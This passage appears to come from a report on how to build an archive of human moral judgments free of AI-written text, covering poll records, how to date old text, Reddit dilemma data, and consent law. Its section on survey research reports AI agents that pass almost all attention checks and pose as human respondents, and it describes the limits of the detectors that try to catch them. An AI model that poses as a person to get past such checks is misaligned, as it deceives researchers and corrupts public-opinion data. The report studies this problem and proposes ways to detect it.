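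Hewitt and colleagues also found that poll results become outdated as a standard for comparison. They left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed since the most recent poll on it. If organisers save the briefing papers, a later researcher can see which facts participants relied on and judge whether the old answers are still comparable. New polls can fill some gaps. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Pennsylvania Voters Bridge Deep Political Divides* describes one in which support for more visas for low-skilled workers rose from 25 to 50 per cent, though its 175 voters all came from one state. For the America in One Room proposals, Hewitt and colleagues could compare subgroups only by party, because the polls' other breakdowns had never been published.

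### A poll with the wrong year

The democratic reform poll took place in June 2023, not 2022 as Hewitt and colleagues state. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of America in One Room* gives the June date, as does its *Deliberative Poll on Democratic Reform*, the organisers' press release of 10 August 2023. *America in One Room*, by NORC, which selected the sample, also gives 2023 and counts 582 registered voters, the same number that Hewitt and colleagues list. A journalist who watched the poll for Democracy: A Journal of Ideas also remembers it as a June event.

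The results of DeliberationBench do not depend on the year, but the wrong label could mislead someone looking for judgments from before ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022. That person would probably accept a poll labelled 2022 and so include 582 people who deliberated more than six months after the release. They would also place a discussion of voting rules in the year of the 2022 midterm elections, although it took place in 2023.

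Even a correct year can be too vague, because a poll from 2022 might have taken place in December. A Deliberative Poll also has several dates. Participants in the 2021 climate poll answered in early August, in late September and again about a year later. An archive should record the first and last day of each survey and of the discussions, copied from the organisers' own files instead of a later paper. The files need checking too, because Chang and colleagues give the number of German participants as 399 in one place and 402 in another.

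### Objections to deliberation records

Most Deliberative Polls ask what a government or company should do, which is not quite the same as asking what is right or wrong, but some of their questions have moral content. In South Korea in 2011, the share of participants who wanted to continue humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of its nuclear programme rose from 43 to 78 per cent. In Sofia, Bulgaria, in 2007, the share who thought the Roma should live in separate neighbourhoods fell from 43 to 21 per cent.

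The Sofia result may overstate how many participants changed their moral views. Some could have turned against separate neighbourhoods because they saw them as a danger to the whole city, without coming to think that separation was unjust. During the event, the share who agreed that Roma neighbourhoods "breed crime and disease that affect everyone" rose from 60 to 69 per cent. Organisers could distinguish these motives by following each proposal with a moral question ("Would it be wrong to house people separately?") and asking for reasons. The method would also suit purely moral questions, though the briefing would then need arguments from several moral traditions and the panels might include clergy and philosophers.

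People may also give in to the group. Research is divided on whether discussion drives opinion apart. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers, of which about half reported more polarisation and half less. Deliberative Polls mix people at random and give everyone a chance to speak, which should help. But evidence that opinions mixed can't rule out conformity, because people in different rooms would also swap places on the opinion scale if each room drifted towards its own majority. Room codes would let a later researcher check whether members of the same room grew closer in opinion while the rooms grew further apart. That pattern could still come from good arguments that only one room heard, so the researcher would need the transcripts too. Organisers can also have people answer in private, and again months later, when the group is no longer there.

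The organisers also decide which proposals, facts and experts participants encounter, and some have a stake in the result. Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum, and afterwards more participants in each country thought AI had a positive impact. In Spain the share rose from 65.8 to 74.6 per cent. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum on AI agents with 503 people in the United States and India. The forum's partners included Meta, Microsoft and PayPal, and outside bodies such as the Center for Democracy and Technology vetted the briefing. Vetting can catch errors and slanted wording, but reviewers may not notice that an argument is missing.

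Ordinary survey answers also reflect things people have read and heard, but nobody knows what those were, whereas later readers can examine the briefing for a Deliberative Poll. To measure the briefing's effect, organisers could ask two teams with opposing views to write one version each, then randomly assign half the groups to each version. If opinions shifted the same way in both halves, the choice of briefing probably didn't determine the result.

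## Selecting and dating text from before generative AI

Surveys and Deliberative Polls cover only the questions someone thought to ask. People have also left moral judgments in letters, sermons, newspaper columns and web forums, usually without a researcher prompting them. Anyone who collects such text now has to establish how old it is, because a language model may have written the more recent text.

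### Why late 2022 is the usual cut-off

Most collectors use ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 as their cut-off date. Few people had a tool that could write a convincing page on any subject until that release made one free to anyone with an internet connection.

A cut-off of November 2022 is convenient, but some machine-written text is older. Bots have worked on Wikipedia since 2002, news agencies were publishing automated earnings reports by the mid-2010s, and from 2020 companies could use OpenAI's GPT-3 to write marketing copy. Dendro-lowbackground, a dataset of dated scientific abstracts released in August 2026, uses a cut-off at the start of 2021. Little of this early machine-written text contained judgments of anyone's conduct, so a moral archive with the November 2022 cut-off probably contains very little of it. The archivist can also record a date for every text and let readers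 apply a stricter cut-off.

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, people online were comparing older text to low-background steel, which is steel made before the first nuclear test in July 1945. Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, and after 1945 the air carried radioactive particles that ended up in the metal. Builders of sensitive radiation detectors therefore salvaged steel from old shipwrecks. Like that steel, an ordinary newspaper column from 2015 is valuable only for its age, and nobody can make more of it.

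The comparison with steel is limited in two ways. Fallout decays, and Swan notes in *Lab Babble* that modern steelmaking produces clean metal anyway, but machine-written text will remain on the web. A Geiger counter can also identify contaminated steel, whereas no tool reliably identifies machine-written text, so collectors have to rely on dates. The detector used in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026), for example, could reliably recognise only one model's writing in Reddit comments.

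AI developers want old text for a different reason. Futurism's *Sloppy Seconds* describes the fear of "model collapse", in which models trained on other models' output get worse. A developer may want to remove every machine-written paragraph, while an archivist mainly needs to ensure that no machine-written paragraph is mistaken for a person's judgment.

### Graham-Cumming's catalogue

The programmer John Graham-Cumming started a website called Low-background Steel in March 2023 to list material from before AI-generated text became widespread. The site points to collections held elsewhere, including a copy of Wikipedia from August 2022, Project Gutenberg's library of mostly out-of-copyright books, and the Arctic Code Vault, a 2020 snapshot of public software that GitHub stored in a disused mine on Svalbard.

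The catalogue is a good place to start, but nobody chose its contents for their moral judgments. The Code Vault is nearly all software. Wikipedia's rules require editors to describe disputes without taking sides, so its articles contain few verdicts, though they show which arguments people were making. Project Gutenberg has plenty of sermons, novels and essays. But its volunteers still add books, so a file there can be newer than ChatGPT even if the book dates from 1850.

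Readers also need context to understand old text. *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media’s Most Valuable Asset* (2025) argues that media companies should preserve their reporting along with the records needed to understand it. For a newspaper column on divorce, these records might show who wrote and edited it and who read the paper.

### Why later text is worth keeping

An archive that stopped in 2022 would have no later text for comparison. It would also leave out people who were small children then, and questions that hardly anyone had faced, such as whether it is wrong to send a grieving friend a letter that a chatbot wrote.

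Some later material is already at risk. According to EFF, an American digital rights group, The New York Times has begun blocking the Internet Archive, and The Guardian seems to be doing the same. The Times says it is worried about AI companies scraping its articles. The Internet Archive is a non-profit library whose Wayback Machine holds more than a trillion web pages. Publishers sometimes change or remove articles without announcing it, and the Internet Archive's copy is often the only reliable evidence of the original wording.

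Text written since generative AI needs fuller provenance than older text, because its date no longer suggests that a person wrote it. For an essay from 2026, the archivist should try to save the drafts, the version history, the date of the first public copy and the author's account of any AI use. Essays without such evidence should be kept in a separate group. Dendro-lowbackground labels its recent abstracts "human-attributed" instead of "human", since an unknown share were written or edited with a language model.

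### Dating a text that someone else kept

An archivist can seal a new file on the day it arrives. Found text needs evidence that already exists, and the work has five steps:

1. Choose sources by a written rule, such as every advice column in 30 regional newspapers, so that nobody picks texts for their verdicts.
2. Find the latest date by which each text must have existed, usually from the oldest copy or mention that the author and publisher did not control.
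3. Count the independent witnesses to that date. Two witnesses are independent if one organisation's mistake or fraud could not have affected both.
4. Remove reprints, and separate the original wording from later edits.
5. Sample by place and genre.

The dendro-lowbackground dataset illustrates the second and third steps. It gives each of 5,034 abstracts from the preprint site arXiv an "existence bound", a date by which the text already existed. One paper on quantum computing has a bound of 6 June 2017 and one witness, arXiv itself. The software counts organisations rather than copies, so twenty captures by one web archive count as one witness. Because arXiv is the only witness for every abstract, someone who tampered with its records could move every date in the dataset. The entries include a warning about this.

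A correct bound can be much later than the text. The bound for *Gap-planar Graphs* is 28 February 2019, although the paper's identifier shows that its first version dates from August 2017. Many other entries for papers from 2017 and 2018 have that date or the day before. The compilers describe the column as the date of first submission, but they seem to have copied the date of a later update. The later date is safer if the wording changed between the two.

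An existence bound doesn't prove that a person wrote the text. The software estimates how likely that is by combining the date with an assumed share of machine-written text at the time, about 0.4 per cent in 2017. A lack of evidence for a text's date doesn't show that a machine wrote it, since archives never copied most of what people wrote. An archivist should keep undated texts in a separate group.

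The table applies all five steps to an invented web page and a real book. On the web page, a columnist tells a reader to keep his promise to sell a bicycle to a cousin, despite a better offer. The book is Harriet Beecher Stowe's antislavery novel *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, and the archivist has found a scan of an 1891 edition.

| Step | Web page (invented) | *Uncle Tom's Cabin* |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the source | One of the advice columns from 30 regional newspapers | Drawn at random from a list of American novels of the 1850s |
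| Latest date | 2 June 2019, when the Wayback Machine first copied the page. The page itself says 14 March, but the publisher could have changed that. | The scan alone proves only 1891. First editions take the date back to 1852, and the newspaper that serialised the novel takes the opening chapters back to June 1851. |
| Independent witnesses | One by 2 June and two by 20 August, when Common Crawl, a non-profit that copies much of the web, made its own copy. Eight more Wayback copies add none. | The newspaper, the book's publisher and reviews from 1852. Ten libraries with the same edition add none if they all rely on its title page. A dated arrival stamp would count. |
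| Reprints and edits | Three sister papers ran the column, so keep one. The site added a gentler ending in 2023, so store that version separately. | Use the 1852 text, leave out later introductions and check the transcription against images of the pages. |
| Place and genre | The newspaper's region; advice | Maine, where Stowe wrote most of it; fiction |

People who collect old text to train historical language models also check it for anachronisms. One pre-1900 collection excludes documents that mention transistors or refer to five or more later years. This check would catch many modern introductions, but not a novel from 1852 filed under 1891.

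Sampling matters because some kinds of text survive in far greater numbers than others. If a collection from the 1850s has 9,000 newspaper articles from New York and 100 sermons from Georgia, the archivist can oversample the sermons and record the sampling weights, as survey researchers do with small communities. Web archives are similarly unbalanced because they mostly hold English pages from institutions and sites that lasted.

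### Who got into print, and how carefully they had thought

Even a well-dated text may be poor evidence of what most people believed. Several southern US states made it a crime to teach enslaved people to read, so the people with the most at stake in slavery were seldom published. Elsewhere, publishers printed work by only some of the people who could write, and libraries later kept only some of those books.

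Published writing does not always express its author's considered views. A columnist may exaggerate to please readers, and a preacher may defend a doctrine he privately doubts. Novelists write speeches for characters they disagree with. In Harriet Beecher Stowe's *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, the slaveholder Marie St. Clare defends slavery, and a program that collected moral statements without recording the speaker would attribute her opinions to Stowe.

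As with oral teaching, the archivist should record the speaker, the audience, the occasion and anything the author stood to gain. The archivist should fill in the fields for confidence and reflective endorsement only if the author left evidence of them. Most of these authors can no longer answer questions, and none agreed to be included in a moral archive.

### Judgments on a Reddit forum

Some web forums preserve a case, a verdict and reasons together, which makes them more useful than most published text. The Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, or AITA, is the largest known collection of everyday dilemmas and the source of the longer cases in the ETHICS test set. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) explains that each direct reply must give one of four verdicts: the poster is at fault, the other side is, both are, or nobody is. Other users then vote replies up or down.

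Commenters often explain their verdicts. *Morality in the mundane* (2023) extracted these explanations from a large set of comments and grouped them by meaning. The explanations give people's reasons in their own words, which the large values surveys lack.

Scruples, a 2021 collection described in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026), contains 32,000 dilemmas and 625,000 judgments. *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-life Moral Dilemmas* (2022) used more than 100,000 threads. Both collections were published before ChatGPT's release, so all the text in them predates it. *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas* (Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues, 2025) analysed 369,161 posts and 11 million comments. It came out in May 2025, so anyone who needs judgments from before ChatGPT would have to check the date of each post and comment.

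These posts cover matters that values surveys miss. Yudkin and colleagues found that the most common dilemmas were about what people owe to those close to them, and that other topics included broken promises. Xie and Chen report 47 topics, including family, manners and communication, in an overview of the work on 100,000 threads. Many of the dilemmas concern what philosophers would call convention, such as letting passengers off a train before boarding. The people who post them evidently think they could be in the wrong, so an archive of only textbook moral questions would omit much of what people worry about.

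Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, collected 22,451 dilemmas posted between July and December 2024, with 684,360 comments. They were comparing people with language models and wanted posts that the models had not seen in training. These dates are a drawback for an archivist looking for text from before chatbots.

The published version of this collection is also less useful than the originals. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, reworded every post, and the researchers kept only the 7.2 per cent that it never identified as coming from the forum, which left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 judgments. The commenters had read the original posts, so the dataset pairs their verdicts with wording they never saw. The researchers also dropped verdicts that blamed both sides or nobody. They say the two verdicts they kept made up 98.6 per cent of the total, but the shares they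 give for each, 63 and 27 per cent, add up to only 90.

The 1,618 dilemmas also cannot show how often people on the forum agree, because they are spread evenly over five levels of agreement, with 323 or 324 in each. That would be very unlikely in an unadjusted sample. The rewording made it harder for models to recall memorised posts and helped protect the posters' privacy, but an archive would need the originals, under restricted access if necessary.

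The collection shows how varied people's reasons can be. Russo and colleagues used software to identify the values mentioned in each explanation. The ten most common values accounted for 35.2 per cent of mentions by people and 81.6 per cent of mentions by models. If chatbots wrote some of the supposedly human comments, the true difference is probably larger.

Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the later AITA text AI wrote. Stan Ventures' *AI Slop Is Ruining Reddit for Everyone, Say Moderators* reports a guess by moderators that AI may have written or polished nearly half of submissions. Stan Ventures is a marketing company relaying that guess, which concerns posts more than comments. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* found that machine-like comments rose no more in communities where people seek information than in other communities. But this comparison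 would miss a rise that happened everywhere at once, and the study was not about AITA. The older posts are therefore the better reference point, while the 2024 posts are useful as later material of uncertain authorship.

Old and new threads share other weaknesses. Users choose to take part, and some posters surely invent their stories, though the replies may still be sincere. Replies may also depend on who the poster is, not only on what they did. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* cites research in which men and older people tended to get harsher responses.

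Commenters also influence one another. About 18 hours after a post appears, the forum displays the majority verdict. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (Goglia, Vega and Gandelli, 2025) compares comments made before and after that point in over 6,000 threads. Later commenters tended to agree with the majority on whether to favour the poster, but to depart from its exact verdict. For example, they might say that nobody was at fault when the majority had blamed the other side. Goglia and colleagues interpret this as resistance to the majority. However, commenters were not randomly assigned to arrive early or late, so the two groups may differ in other ways. An archive should save the time of every comment so that readers can analyse the early ones separately.

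### Tracing moral sentiment through two centuries of books

Some researchers use computers to measure moral associations in large collections of text. *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2020) used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers and give similar lists to words that appear in similar contexts. Its main source was about 850 billion words from English books published between 1800 and 1999.

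They used a separate set of embeddings for each decade, aligned so that the decades were comparable. From a dictionary of moral terms they took words for virtues and words for vices, and averaged the embeddings in each group to get two central points. They then measured how far a word such as "slavery" was from each point and converted the distances into a probability:

*probability of vice = e^(−distance to vice) ÷ (e^(−distance to vice) + e^(−distance to virtue))*

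If "slavery" were 0.6 from the vice point and 1.0 from the virtue point, its probability of vice would be about 60 per cent. To test the method, the researchers left out one dictionary word at a time and had the method classify it. With books from the 1990s, it classified 90 per cent of the words correctly.

In the early 1800s, "slavery" lay on the border between virtue and vice. Over the next two centuries it moved towards vice, with a drop around the 1860s, the decade of the American Civil War. "Democracy" moved from vice to virtue.

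Both results fit what historians already knew, which gives some reason to trust the method. But they describe words in print, and a word's associations can shift without anyone changing their moral views. More opponents of slavery may have published books, or writers who had always opposed it may have used stronger language. Words can also change meaning. "Propaganda" fell most steeply towards vice among the words listed, surely in part because it went from meaning the spreading of a faith to the spreading of lies. Reprints can also cause dating errors, if an 1891 edition of Stowe's novel is counted as evidence about the 1890s.

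Xie and colleagues also compared their scores with a 2013 Pew survey in which people in 40 countries judged eight topics, including abortion and homosexuality. The scores roughly agreed with the survey. But eight topics is a small test, and the survey was worldwide, while the books were in English and from the 1990s.

The choice of moral words matters too. Xie and Chen found surprisingly little overlap among three widely used word lists meant to capture the same five moral concerns. In *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer* (2023), their group warns about the limits of counting words and instead trains a language model, Mformer, to recognise those concerns in whole passages. Mformer learned from modern news and online discussions, so a historian would have to test it again before using it on sermons from 1850.

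An archivist using any of these measures should keep the score linked to the text. *An unsupervised framework for tracing textual sources of moral change* (Ramezani, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to find the articles behind a shift in a moral score. The method removes one topic at a time and checks whether the score returns to its earlier level. One example in the paper is the change in New York Times coverage of Bill Clinton between December 1997 and March 1998. A historian can then read the articles to see whether anyone in them was making a moral judgment, and who.

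## Keeping AI out of new answers

Unlike a letter written in 1850, an answer to a survey sent out today could easily come from a language model. AI can affect a new record in four ways, and an archivist can prevent only some of them.

| How AI affects the record | Example | What the archivist can do |
|---|---|---|
| A program answers instead of a person | A panel member sets up an AI agent, a program that can operate a web browser by itself, to fill in paid surveys | Prevent it by meeting contributors; screen out most cases on a well-run panel |
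| A person pastes or edits AI text | A contributor has a chatbot write the reasons for their verdict | Prevent it under supervision; screen out some cases online |
| An AI conducts the interview | A chatbot asks why the laptop sale is wrong, then asks follow-up questions | Use human interviewers, or measure the difference with an experiment |
| A person answers alone, but AI has already shaped their view | A contributor discussed a similar promise with a chatbot last month | Measure it only |

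### Programs that take surveys

Survey researchers use attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, to catch simple bots and people who click without reading. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested an AI agent that passed 99.8 per cent of these checks over 6,000 trials. Its answers were also consistent with each other, as one person's would be. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a human.

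The experiment shows what an agent can do, but not how many agents are taking surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent would also need an account with a believable history, on a panel that checks identities and looks for odd patterns across many surveys. They also object that Westwood withheld the code, which prevents others from repeating the test. That is a real drawback, though publishing the code would have given cheats a working tool. The reply is a short letter with no new data.

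*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It flagged 11 to 16 per cent of those on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which supplied the workers for ETHICS, and 1 per cent or fewer on every other platform. The flagged answers looked more like the work of scripted bots than of language models. Differences in quality between human respondents on different platforms mattered several times more than the flagged answers did.

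The survey platform Prolific funded the study and built the detector it used, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Two of the study's authors work for Prolific and a third used to advise it. One of the employees, Andrew Gordon, also co-wrote the reply to Westwood. The reply's lead author is a former adviser to the company. Prolific has an interest in researchers trusting online samples. In validation, the detector caught all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and cleared all 124 completed by people. But the 125 came from only five agents, so the result is weak evidence of how the detector would perform against an agent built to evade it. Westwood, who declined to join the study, objects that outsiders can't examine the tool.

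*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found much higher rates. Between 6 and 41 per cent of online participants failed its AI tests, depending on which of seven platforms they came from, compared with 2.4 per cent of people tested in person. People at home probably pay less attention than people in a laboratory, so some of the online failures may be human. That could explain part of the gap between the two studies, but nobody has shown that it explains the whole gap. Both studies found large differences between platforms, so the choice of platform matters whichever figures are right. The figures will also go out of date quickly. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

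A small share of agents does little harm to a national percentage. Suppose half the public thinks the laptop sale is wrong and agents always answer "wrong". If agents supply 1 per cent of the answers, the result rises from 50 to 50.5 per cent. If they supply 10 per cent, it rises to 55, an error twice the usual margin for a sample of 1,500. Results for small groups are more vulnerable. Smith (2026) reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* that AI-generated respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups and make some answers look nearly universal. A few of them in an oversample could make a community look unanimous when it is not.

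### People who paste or edit AI text

Many more people seem to use AI for help with their answers. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at close to a third in small paid online jobs that involve a lot of writing. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34.3 per cent of people said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. Some of them may have done so only occasionally, so the share of answers written with AI help is probably lower.

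Studies that recorded typing found less AI use on Prolific. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, about 9 per cent of 928 participants submitted text that suggested AI or other outside help, despite measures to deter them. Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people for *A Penny for Your Prompts* and suspected AI use by under 10 per cent of those on Prolific but over 80 per cent of those on Mechanical Turk. Neither study could confirm AI use in individual cases, because people also paste from their own notes.

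AI-text detectors are a poor basis for deleting answers. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, mixed AI answers into three surveys from before 2020. They measured how often a detector rated an AI answer as more suspicious than a human one, which guessing would achieve 50 per cent of the time. The best existing detectors scored roughly 80 to 93 per cent on answers written entirely by AI and 64 to 74 per cent on human answers that AI had polished. When a program imitated one person throughout a survey, the average fell to 61 per cent.

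Wang and colleagues raised this last figure to 75 per cent by looking for patterns across all of a respondent's answers. But when set to wrongly flag 5 per cent of people, their method caught only 28 per cent of the programs. If ten of 1,000 contributors were programs, it would flag about three programs and 50 people. Since most flagged records would contain human judgments, an archivist should mark them and telephone the contributors rather than delete them.

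Asking people not to use AI is easy but may not achieve much. Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI and suspected none of them of using it, but they suspected so few of the others that the difference could easily be chance. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, data quality fell. They also tried three commercial AI agents, which often identified themselves as AI and declined to answer surveys meant for people. Asking respondents whether they are AI would catch agents like these, but not one instructed to pose as a person.

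Heavy-handed warnings can also do harm. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes how people who suspect that AI is involved may add typos to seem human, or hold back opinions because they think an AI is judging them. One calm sentence in the instructions is probably enough.

### When an AI asks the questions

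For one week in December 2025, the AI company Anthropic invited everyone with an account on its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed by a version of Claude. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 users in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Claude asked a set list of questions about people's hopes and fears for AI and adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. Claude then sorted the answers into categories and picked out quotations for a small team of researchers.

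No ordinary team of interviewers could do this in a week. The largest earlier interview studies that Anthropic found had about 60,000 participants each. The follow-up questions also brought out reasons that a questionnaire might have missed. Many people began by talking about productivity, then explained that they really wanted a better life outside work, such as more time with their families. An archivist would similarly like to learn the reasons behind someone's judgment that breaking a promise is wrong.

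But the participants were all Claude users who chose to take part. Only about 2,000 of them, or 2.5 per cent, came from sub-Saharan Africa, home to about 15 per cent of the world's people. Anthropic first wrote that 67 per cent of "people" viewed AI positively, then corrected the sentence to refer only to the interviewees. A moral archive built this way would also leave out everyone who doesn't use chatbots.

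The interviewer may also have affected the answers. People may be politer about AI when an AI is asking, and the interview covered hopes before fears. Every participant had the same kind of interviewer, so nobody can tell how much difference this made. One student in Japan told Claude that "even what I just said doesn't feel like my own opinion".

*Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI interviewers. The researchers randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat about asking for help with academic work, either with a person or with a small language model running on the researchers' own computers. The model asked more than twice as many questions and drew out about 65 per cent more text per interview. The researchers detected no difference in how specific the answers were, but with so few students they could have missed a difference of up to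 three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Only students talking to the model skipped questions. The researchers discarded four interviews from the first day, when the model malfunctioned.

Guven and colleagues measured the quality of the answers but not whether the interviewer changed anyone's opinion. Such influence matters more in a moral archive, given the experiments in which a few minutes with a chatbot shifted moral ratings. In *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, a task force report for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026) warn that an AI interviewer may signal approval or disapproval through its wording or tone. They rate the risk as low when AI only switches between text and speech, moderate when it translates or paraphrases, and high when it can write new questions.

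There are still reasons to use an AI interviewer. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) recommends AI voice interviewers for sensitive topics, where people might give a human the socially acceptable answer, but not where follow-up questions are crucial. Moral interviews often involve both. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 29 of 66 people interviewed by AI rated the absence of a human researcher positively and seven negatively. Some contributors might likewise admit to an unpopular moral view more readily if no person were listening.

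Running the model on the archive's own computers also lets the archivist save it, so a researcher in 2036 could use the same interviewer again. A company may change or withdraw a commercial model without notice.

### A protocol for new answers

1. **Meet contributors where possible.** Guven and colleagues had students answer on site, partly to stop them using AI. If that costs too much, use a panel that recruits its own members and verifies who they are. CloudResearch, which sells access to such a panel, matches each member's government ID to a selfie. This makes fake accounts harder to create but doesn't show who is typing today, so it is worth making short video calls to a random tenth of contributors. Offer another way to prove identity too, since Mercer found that many sincere people refuse to give their details.
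2. **Take the verdict first.** Record it, with the confidence rating, before anyone asks a follow-up question, so that an interviewer's reactions can't affect it.
3. **Collect the reasons in speech.** Rilla and colleagues consider spoken answers harder to automate than typed ones. A contributor could still read out a chatbot's text, so a live interviewer should ask for an example from the contributor's own life. People who can't speak freely at home need a written option.
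4. **If an AI conducts interviews, assign some contributors to a human at random.** Both interviewers should use the same list of neutral prompts, such as "Can you say more about that?", and then ask for the verdict again. If 1,500 contributors divide evenly between the two, the margin of error on the difference in verdicts is about 5 percentage points. Giving only 300 of them a human interviewer raises it to just 6.3 points and saves 450 human interviews.
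5. **Save what the interviewer did.** For an AI, this means the model and its version, its instructions and the full log.
6. **Ask about AI exposure at every session.** These questions should follow the moral ones, so that they don't make contributors think about AI while giving their verdicts.

### Questions about exposure to AI

An archivist can't screen out AI influence that came before the interview. Excluding everyone who has used a chatbot would probably leave a sample older and less connected than the public. The archivist can instead record a few facts about each contributor's exposure to AI. The draft questions below should take about three minutes to answer and cover what people did rather than whether they felt influenced.

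| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| 1. Have you ever used an AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini? If so, roughly when did you start? | Never; month and year; not sure |
| 2. On how many of the past 30 days did you use one? Which did you use most? | 0 to 30; name |
| 3. In the past 30 days, how often did you ask one for advice about a personal problem, or about whether something was right or wrong? | Never; once or twice; about weekly; most days |
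| 4. When did you last do this, and what was it about? Please leave out names. | Date; a few words; prefer not to say |
| 5. Have you ever discussed any of today's questions, or a similar case, with a chatbot? Did its replies favour one side? | Which question; when; which side; can't remember |
| 6. In the past 30 days, has anyone passed on to you a chatbot's advice about how to treat someone? | Yes; no; not sure |
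| 7. In the past week, how often did you read text that you knew AI had written, such as a summary above search results? | Never; some days; every day; not sure |
| 8. Did you use AI for anything today while answering? Your payment does not depend on this. | No; to translate or explain a question; to look something up; to write or correct an answer |

Question 3 is deliberately broad because a conversation about one moral topic may affect views on others. Question 8 distinguishes people who only had a word translated from people who had a chatbot write their reasons.

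All of these answers depend on how well people remember their AI use. Usage records could help check them. Anthropic says it may combine people's interview responses with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude, but such records cover only one company's product. An archivist could instead ask some contributors to count the relevant conversations in their own chat histories and report only the number. Comparing those counts with the answers to question 3 would show how far people misremember.

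Even a contributor who answers "never" to everything may have absorbed a chatbot's argument from a newspaper or a friend without knowing where it came from. People with little exposure to AI are still the closest available comparison group, and they may become harder to find, so an archive that starts now should oversample them.

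## Obtaining consent and protecting contributors

Contributors have to consent to the use of their judgments, reasons and personal details, but nobody can tell them every future use. When members of the Dutch panel rated euthanasia in 2012, neither they nor the researchers could have known that the answers might later help to measure the influence of chatbots. Reddit users who asked strangers about family quarrels in 2018 had no reason to expect that AI researchers would turn such posts into a test set.

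An archivist can at least name existing AI uses on the consent form. A developer might test a language model by checking how well it predicts contributors' answers, train a model on those answers, or build one that imitates a particular contributor. Someone could accept the test but refuse the imitation, so the form should ask about each use separately. For interviews since 23 March 2026, Anthropic lets people make some choices about how it shares their answers. But it also says it may use the answers for "research and improvements", and participants can't tell from that phrase whether this includes training a model.

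### Specific, broad and renewed consent

| Form of consent | What the contributor agrees to | Cost to a long-lived archive |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, given once | One described study | Every new use needs new permission, and by 2076 many contributors will be dead or impossible to find |
| Broad, given once | Future research within a described area | Someone has to judge whether each new project falls within the area, and keep contributors informed |
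| Renewed (also called dynamic) | Each new project, once its purpose is known | The archive has to stay in touch with everyone, and loses people each time it asks |

Each time an archive asks contributors to renew their consent, it is likely to have fewer records it can use. Suppose an archive with 1,500 contributors asks every five years, and 80 per cent of those still taking part reply and agree each time. It could use 960 records after the second renewal in 2036, but only about 160 after the tenth in 2076. The people who keep replying will also tend to be settled and cooperative, so the remaining records will represent the original population less well.

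Broad consent avoids these losses, but it can't cover everything. In April 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, published a draft of its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*. Under the draft, asking people to agree to "scientific research" in general is not enough. The archivist has to name an area of research, then check that each project stays within it and within what contributors would reasonably expect. "Research on how moral judgments differ and change" would probably qualify. A university could then compare the 2026 answers with those of 2036, but a company that wanted to train a customer-service chatbot on the answers would need separate permission.

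One of the EDPB's examples is a network of hospitals that collects patients' data under broad consent. An ethics committee reviews every project, and each is announced on a website and in a newsletter. After five years, the hospitals ask returning patients whether they may go on collecting data. They can use the data they already hold for a longer period, fixed in advance. A moral archive could work similarly. Contributors would give broad consent for research on moral opinion, and the archive would ask for consent again for anything else, including new kinds of AI use. If a contributor didn't reply to a new request, only the original permission would apply.

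Consent must also be freely given. The EDPB accepts payment for lost earnings but warns that a payment that makes up a large part of someone's income may distort their choice. It advises against relying on consent where there is any doubt that people such as prisoners or pupils can refuse. An archivist who wants to include prisoners should therefore recruit them through someone who has no power over them, and may need another legal basis for keeping their answers.

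### European law as a worked case

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable living people. Article 9 prohibits using data that reveal "religious or philosophical beliefs", among other sensitive matters, unless an exception applies. A bare verdict on the laptop sale hardly reveals a philosophical belief, but someone who adds that breaking a promise is a sin has revealed a religious one. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) says that the article also covers sensitive facts that others can infer. Since an archivist can't know in advance what reasons people will give, it is safest to treat every full record as sensitive.

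The three exceptions that matter most to an archive apply when the contributor has given explicit consent, when the contributor has deliberately made the information public, and when European or national law authorises its use for research or for archiving in the public interest. The regulation's preamble describes archiving in the public interest as the work of bodies with a legal duty to preserve records, so a charity or university project may not qualify as this kind of archive.

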